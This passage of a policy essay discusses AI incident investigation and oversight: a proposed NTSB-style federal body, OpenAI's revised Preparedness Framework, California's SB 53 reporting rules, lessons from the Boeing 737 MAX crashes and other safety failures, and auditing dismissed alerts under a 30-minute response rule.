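Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told the public to imagine an aircraft manufacturer setting the limits of a crash investigation. Fortune (2026) repeats his comparison and calls for a regulator that can compel companies to cooperate. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI propose a federal body modelled on the NTSB. It would have the power to demand documents and testimony, and could bring in experts such as METR. To protect developers, it would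 investigate only after a clear trigger, examine only the incident in question, and keep certain information confidential.

Giving an investigative body legal power would solve the access problem better than METR's proposal can. Congress would also have to decide how lawyers may use the body's findings. California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and engineers who expect their statements to be used in court have good reason to say little. The body would still need people who understand the models, and most of them work for the companies it would investigate.

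### How the rules can fail

A developer that writes its own thresholds can loosen them when they become a burden. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause weakens the policy when the pressure to ignore it is greatest, but a developer that stopped alone might fall behind a careless one.

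California's SB 53 makes it harder for large developers to change their safety frameworks quietly. They must publish the frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. If they don't follow their own framework, the state can seek a fine of up to $1 million. For a company that spends billions on training, the fine matters less than the publicity. A regulator could approve the thresholds instead, but it would still know less about the models than the developer.

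Reporting an anomaly achieves nothing if nobody acts on the report. In October 2018 a faulty sensor caused the nose of a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX to pitch down repeatedly. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, and they landed safely. The crew recorded only some of what had happened, and mechanics cleared the aircraft to fly. The next morning the plane crashed with a different crew, killing all 189 people aboard.

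The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people. Aviation had a reporting system, independent investigators and a crash estimate, but no rule that grounded the aircraft when the estimate was that high.

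In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), the safety researcher Carl Macrae argued that hospitals had copied aviation's habit of collecting incident reports but not its investigations, so they collected too many reports and did too little with them. California could repeat the mistake. Its Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027, but SB 53 doesn't require it to find out why an incident happened.

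People can also follow a rule so closely that they stop asking what it is for. NASA had a launch constraint on the shuttle's seals, but signing a waiver for it became a routine step before each flight. The commission on Three Mile Island found that the nuclear industry had come to equate meeting regulations with being safe.

OpenAI's 30-minute limit could have the same effect. A tired responder has to either stop an expensive run or declare the alert false. If she declares it false, she will still be logged as having answered on time. The company could require her to write an explanation that someone else can check, and have a different team reopen a random sample of dismissed alerts. If that team re-examined 100 of 1,000 dismissals and found three real faults, the best estimate for the whole set would be about 30, though with so small a sample the true number could be between about 6 and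 85.
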